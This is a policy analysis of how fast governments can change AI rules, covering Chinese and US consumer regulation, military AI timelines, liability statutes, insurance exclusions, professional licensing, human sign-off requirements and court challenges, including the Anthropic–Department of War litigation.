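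China has tightened its rules on consumer AI. On 27 December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would require a service to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if someone threatened suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, 200 days after the draft. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents as the rules approached (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, July 2026). But China's general rules on generative AI, from 2023, do not apply to organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public. A laboratory or an arms manufacturer may therefore use a model internally that it could not offer to consumers.

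Some American states also became stricter. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind children at least every three hours to take a break.

The military times look much shorter than the consumer ones:

| Change | Time | Target or result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a US anti-drone weapon | 10 days from complete information | Target |
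| Latest AI models in use at the US Department of War | 30 days from public release | Target |
| Update of the US directive on autonomous weapons | 90 days from the president's memorandum | Target |
| First US exemption for an American-built driverless taxi | 104 days from the program's opening to such vehicles | Result |
| China's stricter rules on human-like AI services | 200 days from draft to entry into force | Result |
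| The EU's delay of its duties for high-risk AI | 250 days from proposal to entry into force | Result |
| FDA De Novo review of an AI device | 372 days (median, 2024) | Result |

The comparison favors the military because it sets military targets against consumer results. A fair test would use the dates on which the Barrier Removal Board received requests and granted waivers. When a consumer regulator could act alone, as the FDA did with its January guidance, it was not obviously slower than Hegseth. The clearer difference is in how much each could change alone. Congress had set the limits on patient-facing software and driverless taxis, while Hegseth could change many of the limits on military AI himself.

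### What still slows the military

Hegseth still needs Congress for some changes. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for fiscal 2026 sets binding requirements on AI, including cybersecurity frameworks and teams to assess the systems. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements. Hegseth also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, a year after he announced it. Its planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

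Safety testing could be a bigger obstacle if AI improves quickly. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms differ substantially from the approved version. If its maker replaced the model every four months and each of the two reviews took a month, every version would spend half of its four months under review, even if testing took no time. Officials would have to waive the review, exempt routine updates or keep an older model in the weapon.

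The department can also tighten its internal rules as quickly as it can relax them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, the department's developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human has had to approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security. These rules took effect eight days after the department's chief information officer approved them.

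AI companies can set limits through their contracts. In January Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services, which would stop vendors from forbidding particular lawful military uses. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted the company, and an appeals court has since upheld that decision, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year. Ending a contract removes a vendor's restrictions, but the agency also loses the vendor's models. Few companies make the best AI, so a government that wants it within 30 days can't drop many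 of them.

Commanders may also hold back, because they are responsible for what their weapons do. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The army then restricted automatic firing. A Pentagon waiver does not make an officer trust a system. Six of the ten officials in GAO's survey said that their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Still, these doubts have not kept AI out of combat. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon has recently used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran.

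### Effects that household statistics would miss

If governments free their own uses first, the capability-impact gap will differ greatly between sectors, and an average will hide the difference. Defence and research and development each make up very roughly 3.5% of the US economy. Suppose AI reaches both after two months and everything else after three years. The average gap, weighted by spending, is

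0.07 × 2 + 0.93 × 36 ≈ 34 months

A forecaster who knew only this average would expect nearly three years of calm, but in that time AI could have changed the balance of power between states or sped up AI research.

Economic statistics would provide little early evidence of AI's effects. Statisticians generally value the output of the armed forces at cost because it isn't sold in a market. If an intelligence agency used AI to read ten times as many documents on the same budget, measured GDP would not change. Statisticians also value much of the research that companies do for themselves at cost. Spending on data centres would show up in GDP, but hospital waiting times, life expectancy and the price of a legal consultation would hardly change.

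Intelligence analysts would also have more capable AI than clinics. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target and time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, an analyst's model will have a time horizon three to seven times as long as that of a clinic's model that went without updates during a De Novo review of median length.

The gap between military and civilian rules may not last, because military and civilian AI are often the same product. Once a model works well on military networks, it is harder to argue against using it in a civilian hospital on the grounds of quality. A government could also open part of its civilian economy by suspending the rules in special economic zones, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. The armed forces offer a more direct route, because they run hospitals. The US military health system covers about 9.5 million people, including retirees and families, and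 a federal statute already lets its doctors practise in any state if they are licensed in one. The statute applies to human professionals, and the FDA's rules would still apply to the software. But if military doctors used an AI to treat soldiers' children for ear infections, they would produce the evidence that a civilian regulator would ask for.

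## Liability, professional licences and the required human signature

Results from military hospitals might persuade the FDA to clear an AI doctor, or the agency might waive its review. But neither the FDA nor the president controls the licensing and liability rules. State licensing law would still forbid a civilian clinic from running the AI without a human doctor, and if the AI harmed a patient, a court could still order the clinic or the developer to pay.

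Waiving premarket approval may even increase a company's legal risk. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law suits over devices with premarket approval, because the FDA has already judged their safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let patients sue over devices cleared through the 510(k) route. If a government lets a high-risk AI device skip premarket approval, the maker can sell it sooner but loses this protection from lawsuits.

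### Statutes that remove liability

Congress has often limited liability when it wanted something that private firms thought too risky to supply. More than 50 federal statutes make private parties immune and let victims sue the government instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation* (2010). Four liability statutes show how much the scope and the time to enact can vary:

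| Statute | Whom it protects | What victims can still get | Time to enact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, 2001 | Airlines, aircraft makers and airports sued over the attacks of 11 September | Limited damages, or money from a federal fund | 11 days after the attacks |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Makers, distributors and prescribers of emergency medical products | Damages for wilful misconduct, or money from a federal fund | 59 days after the president asked for it |
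| Swine flu act, 1976 | Vaccine makers and vaccinators | Damages from the federal government | 141 days after the president announced the vaccination programme |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Nuclear operators and their suppliers | Currently up to about $16.3 billion per accident | Three years after Congress opened nuclear power to private firms |

The PREP Act is the most likely of the four to cover an AI system. It lets the health secretary declare that a disease or other threat to health is an emergency, or credibly could become one, and name the products that people should use against it. Patients then generally cannot sue over harm from those products. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court in Washington. The Act also bars courts from reviewing the declaration and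 overrides conflicting state rules.

The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) lists devices with emergency use authorization among the products that the Act can cover. The Act could therefore almost immediately bar suits over an AI diagnostic tool authorized in a pandemic. The health secretary published the COVID-19 declaration under the Act on 17 March 2020, but it applied retroactively from 4 February, four days after the public health emergency began. The Act covers only medical products, so it wouldn't protect an AI lawyer or accountant.

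Congress passed the Act quickly, although there was no pandemic at the time. The White House (2005) asked for liability protection for vaccine makers on 1 November, and President Bush signed the Act on 30 December. Its sponsors planned to attach it to a spending bill that Congress had to pass, which let it skip committee debate, according to California Healthline's *Republican Legislators Completing Bill To Protect Avian Flu Vaccine Makers*.

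Injured people have received very little under the Act. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,152 COVID-19 claims by June 2026. HRSA, the federal agency that runs the compensation fund, had decided 7,407 of them and paid 60. Many claims may have been baseless, and 2,944 failed because the claimant didn't send the medical records. But another 2,633 failed because the claimant missed a one-year deadline. Such a deadline would be a serious problem for people injured by an AI whose mistakes take years to notice.

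Price-Anderson leaves much more money for victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each nuclear site buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country owes up to $165.9 million:

$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

Congress decides who pays for any damage above that amount. If six AI developers formed a similar pool, each would owe about $2.6 billion after a disaster, which the largest could probably afford. However, it may be hard to tell which AI model, if any, caused a fraud or a wrong diagnosis, whereas a reactor accident happens at a known place and time.

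The nuclear industry still considers the cap on its liability necessary for building new reactors, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. Unlike emergency waivers, which usually lapse, a liability shield can last for decades because an industry that developed under one will lobby to keep it.

Both laws cover physical products. The closest precedent for software is the Y2K Act of July 1999, which limited damages in suits over computers misreading the year 2000. Congress passed it before most of the expected harm, with a fixed deadline less than six months away. But Congress never passed a general shield for businesses against COVID-19 suits, though senators debated one in May 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability*, 2020).

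### Bills for and against AI developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act on 12 June 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over their systems' errors if a licensed professional was using the AI to serve a client, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. The developer would have to meet conditions that include publicly disclosing information about the AI. VentureBeat reports that doctors, lawyers and engineers would still face the usual malpractice standards.

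The bill would make the human signature more important, because a developer would be protected when a doctor used its AI but not when a patient used it directly. Developers would then have a reason to keep the doctor involved. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Other legislators want to make AI companies easier to sue. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because their AI acted autonomously. Congress might still pass a liability shield within weeks of a shock, as it did in 2001, but there is little sign that a majority would support one without a shock.

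### When insurers refuse

Insurers can block a product the government has already decided to use. In March 1976, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American against swine flu. Manufacturers began producing the vaccine, but their insurers would not cover it. *Liability*, a chapter in Neustadt and Fineberg's history of the programme, explains that the insurers worried less about losing in court than about the cost of defending a huge number of groundless suits. They could not set a price because they had no experience to help them estimate that cost.

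An insurance lobbyist's call on 25 June shocked health officials, who had dealt only with the manufacturers. By late July, 100 million doses sat in vats because the manufacturers refused to bottle them. The insurers gave their final refusal on 30 July. Congress received a new bill two days later, just as the press began to report deaths from a mysterious disease in Pennsylvania. The next chapter, *Legislation*, recounts that officials briefly thought the disease might be swine flu. Ford signed the bill on 12 August, 13 days after the insurers' refusal.

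An AI that advised millions of patients would present insurers with a similar problem, and some are already withdrawing coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The definition covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury and property damage (Jones Day, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for other policies, including the errors and omissions insurance that professionals buy against their own mistakes.

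It is unclear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Big “I” quotes a prediction that 95% would do so immediately. But in July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers might still be deciding, that customers could negotiate, and that some insurers might charge more instead of refusing cover. Munich Re and Armilla already sell insurance for generative AI.

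Insurance policies usually run for a year. If renewals are spread evenly, the average customer will wait six months for new terms after insurers change their minds. A government that can't wait could share the losses. After the September 2001 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act made them offer it again, with the federal government paying part of any very large loss. The act became law 441 days after the attacks, compared with 11 days for the airlines' liability shield.

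### Licences that belong to the states

States have licensed doctors since the nineteenth century, and the Supreme Court upheld their power to do so in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Federal officials can challenge a licensing board, but this is slow. In June 2010 the Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, for telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled over four and a half years later, in February 2015, that such a board must obey antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The ruling left the state's licensing statute in place.

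The federal government has much more freedom in its own hospitals. In November 2020 the Department of Veterans Affairs issued a rule that lets its health professionals work across state lines despite conflicting state law. Patients injured by federal employees also generally have to sue the government rather than the employee. A president who wanted AI doctors quickly could therefore start with veterans' hospitals, though someone with a state licence would probably still have to sign the prescriptions.

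### Ways around a rule that stays on the books

Companies can sometimes move work to a place with looser rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court let national banks charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate allowed in the bank's home state. South Dakota abolished its limit, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. Other states kept their limits, but these no longer protected residents with a Citibank card.

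This would not work for an AI doctor in Utah treating patients in Texas, because the law of the patient's state normally applies. It would work better for tasks in which the client never deals with the AI, such as checking an engineering calculation. American hospitals have long sent night-time scans to radiologists abroad for a preliminary reading. Medicare doesn't pay for services performed outside the country, so an American radiologist has often done the final reading the next morning. An AI could write the preliminary report under the same arrangement.

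A rule can also lose most of its effect if the government doesn't enforce it. In December 2014 Congress stopped the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis programmes, although selling cannabis was still a federal crime. Dispensaries operated openly, but many banks refused their business for years because a later government might prosecute. Hospitals and malpractice insurers would probably be just as cautious about an AI that the authorities merely tolerated. Individuals have less to lose, and millions of people already ask chatbots for medical and legal advice. No licensing law stops them from following that advice when they treat a cold or write their own will.

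The simplest way around a licensing law is for a licensed person to sign whatever the AI recommends. The researcher Carl Shulman has remarked that a licensee could pass on the AI's advice mechanically. Some professionals already come close to this. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims flagged by a computer program in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system.

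Even people who look carefully may defer to an AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The test was artificial, since about a quarter of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. But the radiologists knew they were being studied, and a doctor signing the two-hundredth prescription of the day would probably be less careful.

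Courts punish some people who sign without checking. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (2025) mentions lawyers whom judges sanctioned for citing fake cases from ChatGPT. Those errors were easy to prove because anyone could look up the cases. Careless approval can be harder to prove in medicine, where a patient who received the wrong drug might never find out how long the doctor spent on the decision.

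### One physician and a thousand decisions

Suppose an AI service gets 1,000 requests a day, and one physician has to review every decision. The physician works eight hours (480 minutes) and spends *m* minutes on each review. The number of decisions that reach patients each day is

output = min(1,000, 480/*m*)

If the physician's time costs $150 an hour, the results are as follows:

| Time per review | Decisions one physician can sign per day | Physicians needed for 1,000 a day | Cost per decision |
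|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 42 | $50 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 11 | $12.50 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 5 | $5 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 2 | $1.25 |
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 1 | 5 cents |

The required signature limits output if reviews take longer than 29 seconds. With faster reviews, the physician can keep up with demand but probably can't read the patient's history. At 30 seconds, the physician delays some patients and may still catch hardly any errors.

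Whether a physician's review is worth its cost depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in one decision out of 100, and a two-minute review catches half of the mistakes, each mistake caught costs $1,000 of the physician's time. If the AI improves to one mistake in 10,000 decisions, that cost rises to $100,000. The physician would also come across a mistake only about once every eight weeks, which would make it hard to stay alert.

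Liability discourages physicians from signing too fast. A physician who signed 240 decisions a day for 220 days a year would sign 52,800. With the less accurate AI, 264 of them would contain a mistake that the physician missed. If one in 1,000 of those led to a malpractice claim, the physician would face about 0.26 claims a year. *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena et al., 2011) found that 7.4% of US physicians faced a claim each year, so this would be more than three times the usual risk. An insurer might respond by raising the premium or limiting how many decisions the physician may sign. But physicians would have much less reason to slow down if Congress gave them immunity while keeping the signature rule.

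Nationally, the signature requirement would do little to limit AI use at first. Americans visit doctors' offices roughly a billion times a year. If an AI handled all of those visits and a physician spent two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would occupy about 19,000 full-time physicians, or roughly 2% of the country's one million or so. The requirement would become a constraint only if AI made medical advice so cheap that people asked for much more of it. With 100 times as many decisions, the reviews would take about 1.9 million physicians, and training each one takes at least seven years after college.

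A state could avoid that limit by letting one signature cover many decisions. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a doctor had to spend two minutes on each adjustment, a single patient would take more than nine hours a day. Instead, the FDA approves the pump's software and the doctor prescribes the pump once. In 2015 Pennsylvania's physician general signed a standing order that let anyone in the state get naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, from a pharmacy. A similar order for an AI could cover millions of patients, though the official who signed it would take the blame if it went wrong.

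Legislators can also make the signature requirement stricter by limiting how many cases one person may handle. In the 1980s some American laboratories rushed through cervical smears and missed cancers. Under a federal law of 1988, the people who screen these smears may examine at most 100 slides by hand in 24 hours, or just under five minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. When a computer picks out the areas to check and the screener looks only at those, each slide counts as half, so the limit is 200. If a state limited each physician to 200 AI prescriptions a day, a faster AI would not raise that limit.

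## How courts slow or undo emergency deregulation

If a government let an AI prescribe without a doctor's signature, a medical association could ask a court to restore the requirement. Judges can suspend such a change within weeks, annul it a year later, or decide that the association has no right to sue. The resulting delay is the court delay *C* in the legal lag, which is hard to forecast because it is zero for most changes and very long for a few.

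### What a hurried change has to survive

When a US agency relaxes a rule, judges check whether a statute allows the change, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it gave good reasons.

An agency can lose on the first point even if the statute seems to give it broad power. The Federal Communications Commission could "modify" any requirement that telephone companies publish their prices, and it used that power to exempt every long-distance company except AT&T. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that "modify" allows only moderate changes.

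Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. That year, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told them to find the best reading themselves. This affects deregulation as much as regulation. The FDA could no longer count on deference if it narrowed the legal definition of a medical device to exempt an AI doctor, or if it broadened the definition to cover more AI systems.

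Under the *major questions doctrine*, the executive also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. A 2003 law let the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency, and in August 2022 the Biden administration tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion of debt. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the law did not authorize the cancellation. A president who used an old emergency power to waive licensing laws for AI across the economy would face the same objection, though a pilot program with ten companies probably wouldn't.

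The second check is the requirement to consult the public before changing a rule, known as notice and comment. An agency can skip this step for good cause, meaning that consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In January 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let manufacturers pay a penalty to keep selling truck engines that exceeded a pollution limit. It skipped consultation because one manufacturer was about to run out of permits. That manufacturer's competitors sued, and in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) an appeals court annulled the rule, holding that one company's trouble was not an emergency.

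An emergency also becomes a weaker excuse for skipping consultation as time passes. In October 2020 the Trump administration tightened the rules for skilled foreign workers without consultation, citing pandemic job losses. A judge struck down the rules 54 days later, partly because officials had waited more than six months after the layoffs began. In a gradual race with China, a judge could similarly ask why an agency hadn't used the previous year to consult.

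The third check comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency must justify removing a rule much as it must justify making one, and found that officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. In 2009 the Court added that an agency doesn't have to prove its new policy is better than the old one, but must explain the change more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings.

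A fast takeoff could make it easier for agencies to find good reasons for dropping a rule. If the FDA required a doctor to check an AI's prescriptions and dropped the requirement a year later, it could cite tests of a much better model. But someone would have to run those tests and write up the results, which officials in a hurry tend to skip.

### From the measure to the judgment

The table shows times in days from the government's action. The first two cases are the best-known tests of how fast American courts can stop a president who claims emergency powers, though neither involved deregulation.

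| Government action | First ruling against it | Final ruling | Was the action in effect meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills, 1952 | 21 days | 55 days | Yes |
| Tariffs on most countries, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days | Yes |
| Removal of the airbag rule, 1981 | About 7 months | About 20 months | Yes |
| Exemption for truck engines, 2012 | 133 days | 133 days | Yes |
| Suspension of methane limits, 2017 | 28 days | 28 days | Yes |
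| Cancellation of student debt, 2022 | 58 days | 310 days | No |

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him on 29 April, an appeals court suspended that ruling, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving the president that power in 1947. The case shows that judges can stop a president quickly even in wartime, but 55 days from seizure to final decision is unusually fast for a case that reaches the Supreme Court.

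The tariff case took a more typical course. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. Small importers sued on 14 April, and the Court of International Trade ruled for them on 28 May. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, so importers kept paying. The appeals court ruled against the tariffs on 29 August but left them in place pending Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court heard the case in November and held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

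The government therefore collected the tariffs for 268 days after a court first found them unlawful, and the president quickly replaced some of them under another statute. The government can refund tariffs, but if a court annulled an AI waiver after 324 days, the ruling would not undo the harm to patients the AI had already misdiagnosed.

Opponents who can't wait for a final ruling ask for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that suspends the measure while the case continues. They must show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour them. A decision usually takes a few weeks to a few months. In two AI cases in 2026, the decisions came 17 and 39 days after the suits were filed.

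A government that loses in court may still get much of what it wanted. After the State Farm ruling, officials had to write a new rule, and carmakers did not have to start fitting airbags or automatic belts until the 1987 model year, about five years later than originally planned.

### How often the government loses

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school, tracked lawsuits over agency policy in Trump's first term. Agencies won just over 20% of roughly 250 disputes, compared with about 70% of such cases in earlier administrations.

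The institute counted a case as a loss for the agency if a court ruled against it or if it withdrew the policy after someone sued. The tally includes immigration rules and other policies besides deregulation. It covers only policies that somebody challenged, and campaign groups with limited money challenge the policies that are easiest to defeat. If opponents challenged one third of all relaxations and won 78% of those cases, 26% of all relaxations would fail.

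Haste caused many of the early defeats. In the methane case in the table, for example, the EPA suspended its own limits for 90 days without legal grounds. An agency rushing to deregulate AI could make the same kind of mistake. However, the Supreme Court has been friendlier to the second Trump administration, and in 2025 it granted most of the government's emergency requests to suspend lower-court rulings.

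### Changes that judges rarely stop

The fastest legal tools for deregulation are also the hardest to challenge in court. Decisions under Section 564, the FDA's emergency power, are "committed to agency discretion", which largely removes them from judicial review. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

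That presumption has limits. In August 2017 the FDA let e-cigarettes stay on sale until 2022 without the review a statute required. Paediatricians sued, and in May 2019 a judge ruled that the agency had gone beyond enforcement discretion and in effect suspended the law. By then the share of high school students who vaped had risen from about 12% to 27%. The judge gave manufacturers ten months to apply for approval, so most products remained on sale.

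Courts may also leave an unlawful permission in place because withdrawing it would do too much damage. In 2012 an appeals court found fault with an EPA decision but left it in force, because a new power plant depended on it and stopping the plant could have caused blackouts. If AI already balanced a power grid, a judge might be just as reluctant to order its removal. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to deploy its AI as widely as possible before the ruling.

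The need to show personal harm, called *standing*, can block lawsuits over civilian changes as well as military ones. In 2020, environmental groups sued over the EPA's pandemic memo on enforcement discretion, and a judge dismissed the case in July for lack of standing. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who objected to the FDA's looser rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, because they neither prescribed nor took it. A group worried about AI safety in general would probably fail for the same reason. Radiologists who lost work to an AI would have a better chance, because lost income counts as harm.

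Since *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a federal judge can generally block a presidential policy only for the people who sued, not for everyone in the country. The ruling's effect is limited because it did not change judges' power to annul an agency's rule for everyone, and people can still sue as a class. Thirteen days after the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the birthright citizenship order at issue in the case for a nationwide class of children.

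### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most important AI case so far began when Anthropic insisted on limiting how the Department of War could use its model Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Hegseth met the company on 24 February and gave it three days to drop these limits. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

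On 27 February the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth based his designation of the company on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Lin (2026) said the department could stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no power to order contractors to boycott it.

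Lin treated the government's speed as evidence that it had made up its reasons after deciding. Officials wrote their justification one business day after Hegseth's announcement and issued the formal designation two business days later. The government cited a case in which the Supreme Court had accepted a decision made with a preferred outcome in mind, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March an official warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and a week later he no longer made that claim.

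The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was much more deferential, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

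On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The California case had depended partly on a statute that requires an "adversary", but the statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company for openly building in safety limits.

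The two courts also disagreed about the department's haste. The department had skipped steps the statute requires before a designation, but the D.C. Circuit called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The D.C. Circuit also believed the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public statements. In a real emergency, the outcome could therefore depend largely on which judges hear the case.

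Both rulings stand for now. The government can't enforce the wider boycott, but the department can keep Anthropic out of its own systems and contracts. The litigation does not seem to have delayed that exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit never suspended the designation and ruled five days before the department's deadline for phasing out Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before it had a justification (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive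 in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). But full-court rehearings are rare, and Lotshaw reported on 2 December that the court had just declined to rehear a dispute over fast-track deportations (2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted model. That case would have looked more like Youngstown except, importantly, that he could have cited a statute.

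### Lawsuits against state AI laws

The federal government has also gone to court to remove barriers. The president's order of December 2025 created a task force at the U.S. Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The task force cannot displace a state law by itself, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out, so it has to sue and win. By contrast, when Congress deregulated the airlines, it expressly barred the states from regulating fares and routes.

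Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, 134 days after the president's order. LexisNexis (2026) called this the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Its argument had little to do with interstate commerce.

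xAI got some relief without a ruling. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement that the state would not enforce the law against the company until the judge had decided on an injunction. The legislature rewrote the law before that happened.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned software that turns ordinary photos into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect and almost three months after its signing. The Justice Department supported xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because a company facing urgent harm would have sued sooner. He did not decide whether the ban was constitutional,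 and xAI has appealed.

A federal lawsuit is a slow way to remove state restrictions on AI. Nearly a year after the president's order, Colorado's own legislature had changed the state's law, and Minnesota's ban was in force.

### Europe and China

Courts in the European Union are even less able to slow a quick relaxation of the rules. A private party can usually challenge an EU law directly only if the law affects it individually, which rules out most patients' and consumers' groups. The EU's General Court takes about a year and a half to decide a case, and the law normally stays in force in the meantime. If someone had challenged the Digital Omnibus in autumn 2026, the court would probably have ruled in spring 2028, a few months after the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk AI begin.

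A legislature can also shorten court challenges in advance. Germany's LNG Acceleration Act sent lawsuits over the gas terminals straight to the country's highest administrative court, with no appeal.

In China, people can sue over an official decision about themselves, such as a fine or a refused permit. But the Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over defence and foreign affairs, as well as direct challenges to regulations or other generally binding orders. If the government relaxed a rule on AI for everyone, courts would cause almost no delay.

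### Delay, uncertainty or a veto

In the United States the effect of the courts depends mostly on how the government relaxes the rule:

| Instrument | Main weakness in court | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorization or enforcement discretion | Judges rarely review it | Usually none |
| Waiver for named companies | Few, unless a competitor can show harm | Usually none |
| Emergency rule without consultation | No good cause, or poor reasons | Annulment after one to five months, but the agency can try again |
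| Presidential order based on a stretched statute | Lack of authority | Annulment after two months to a year |
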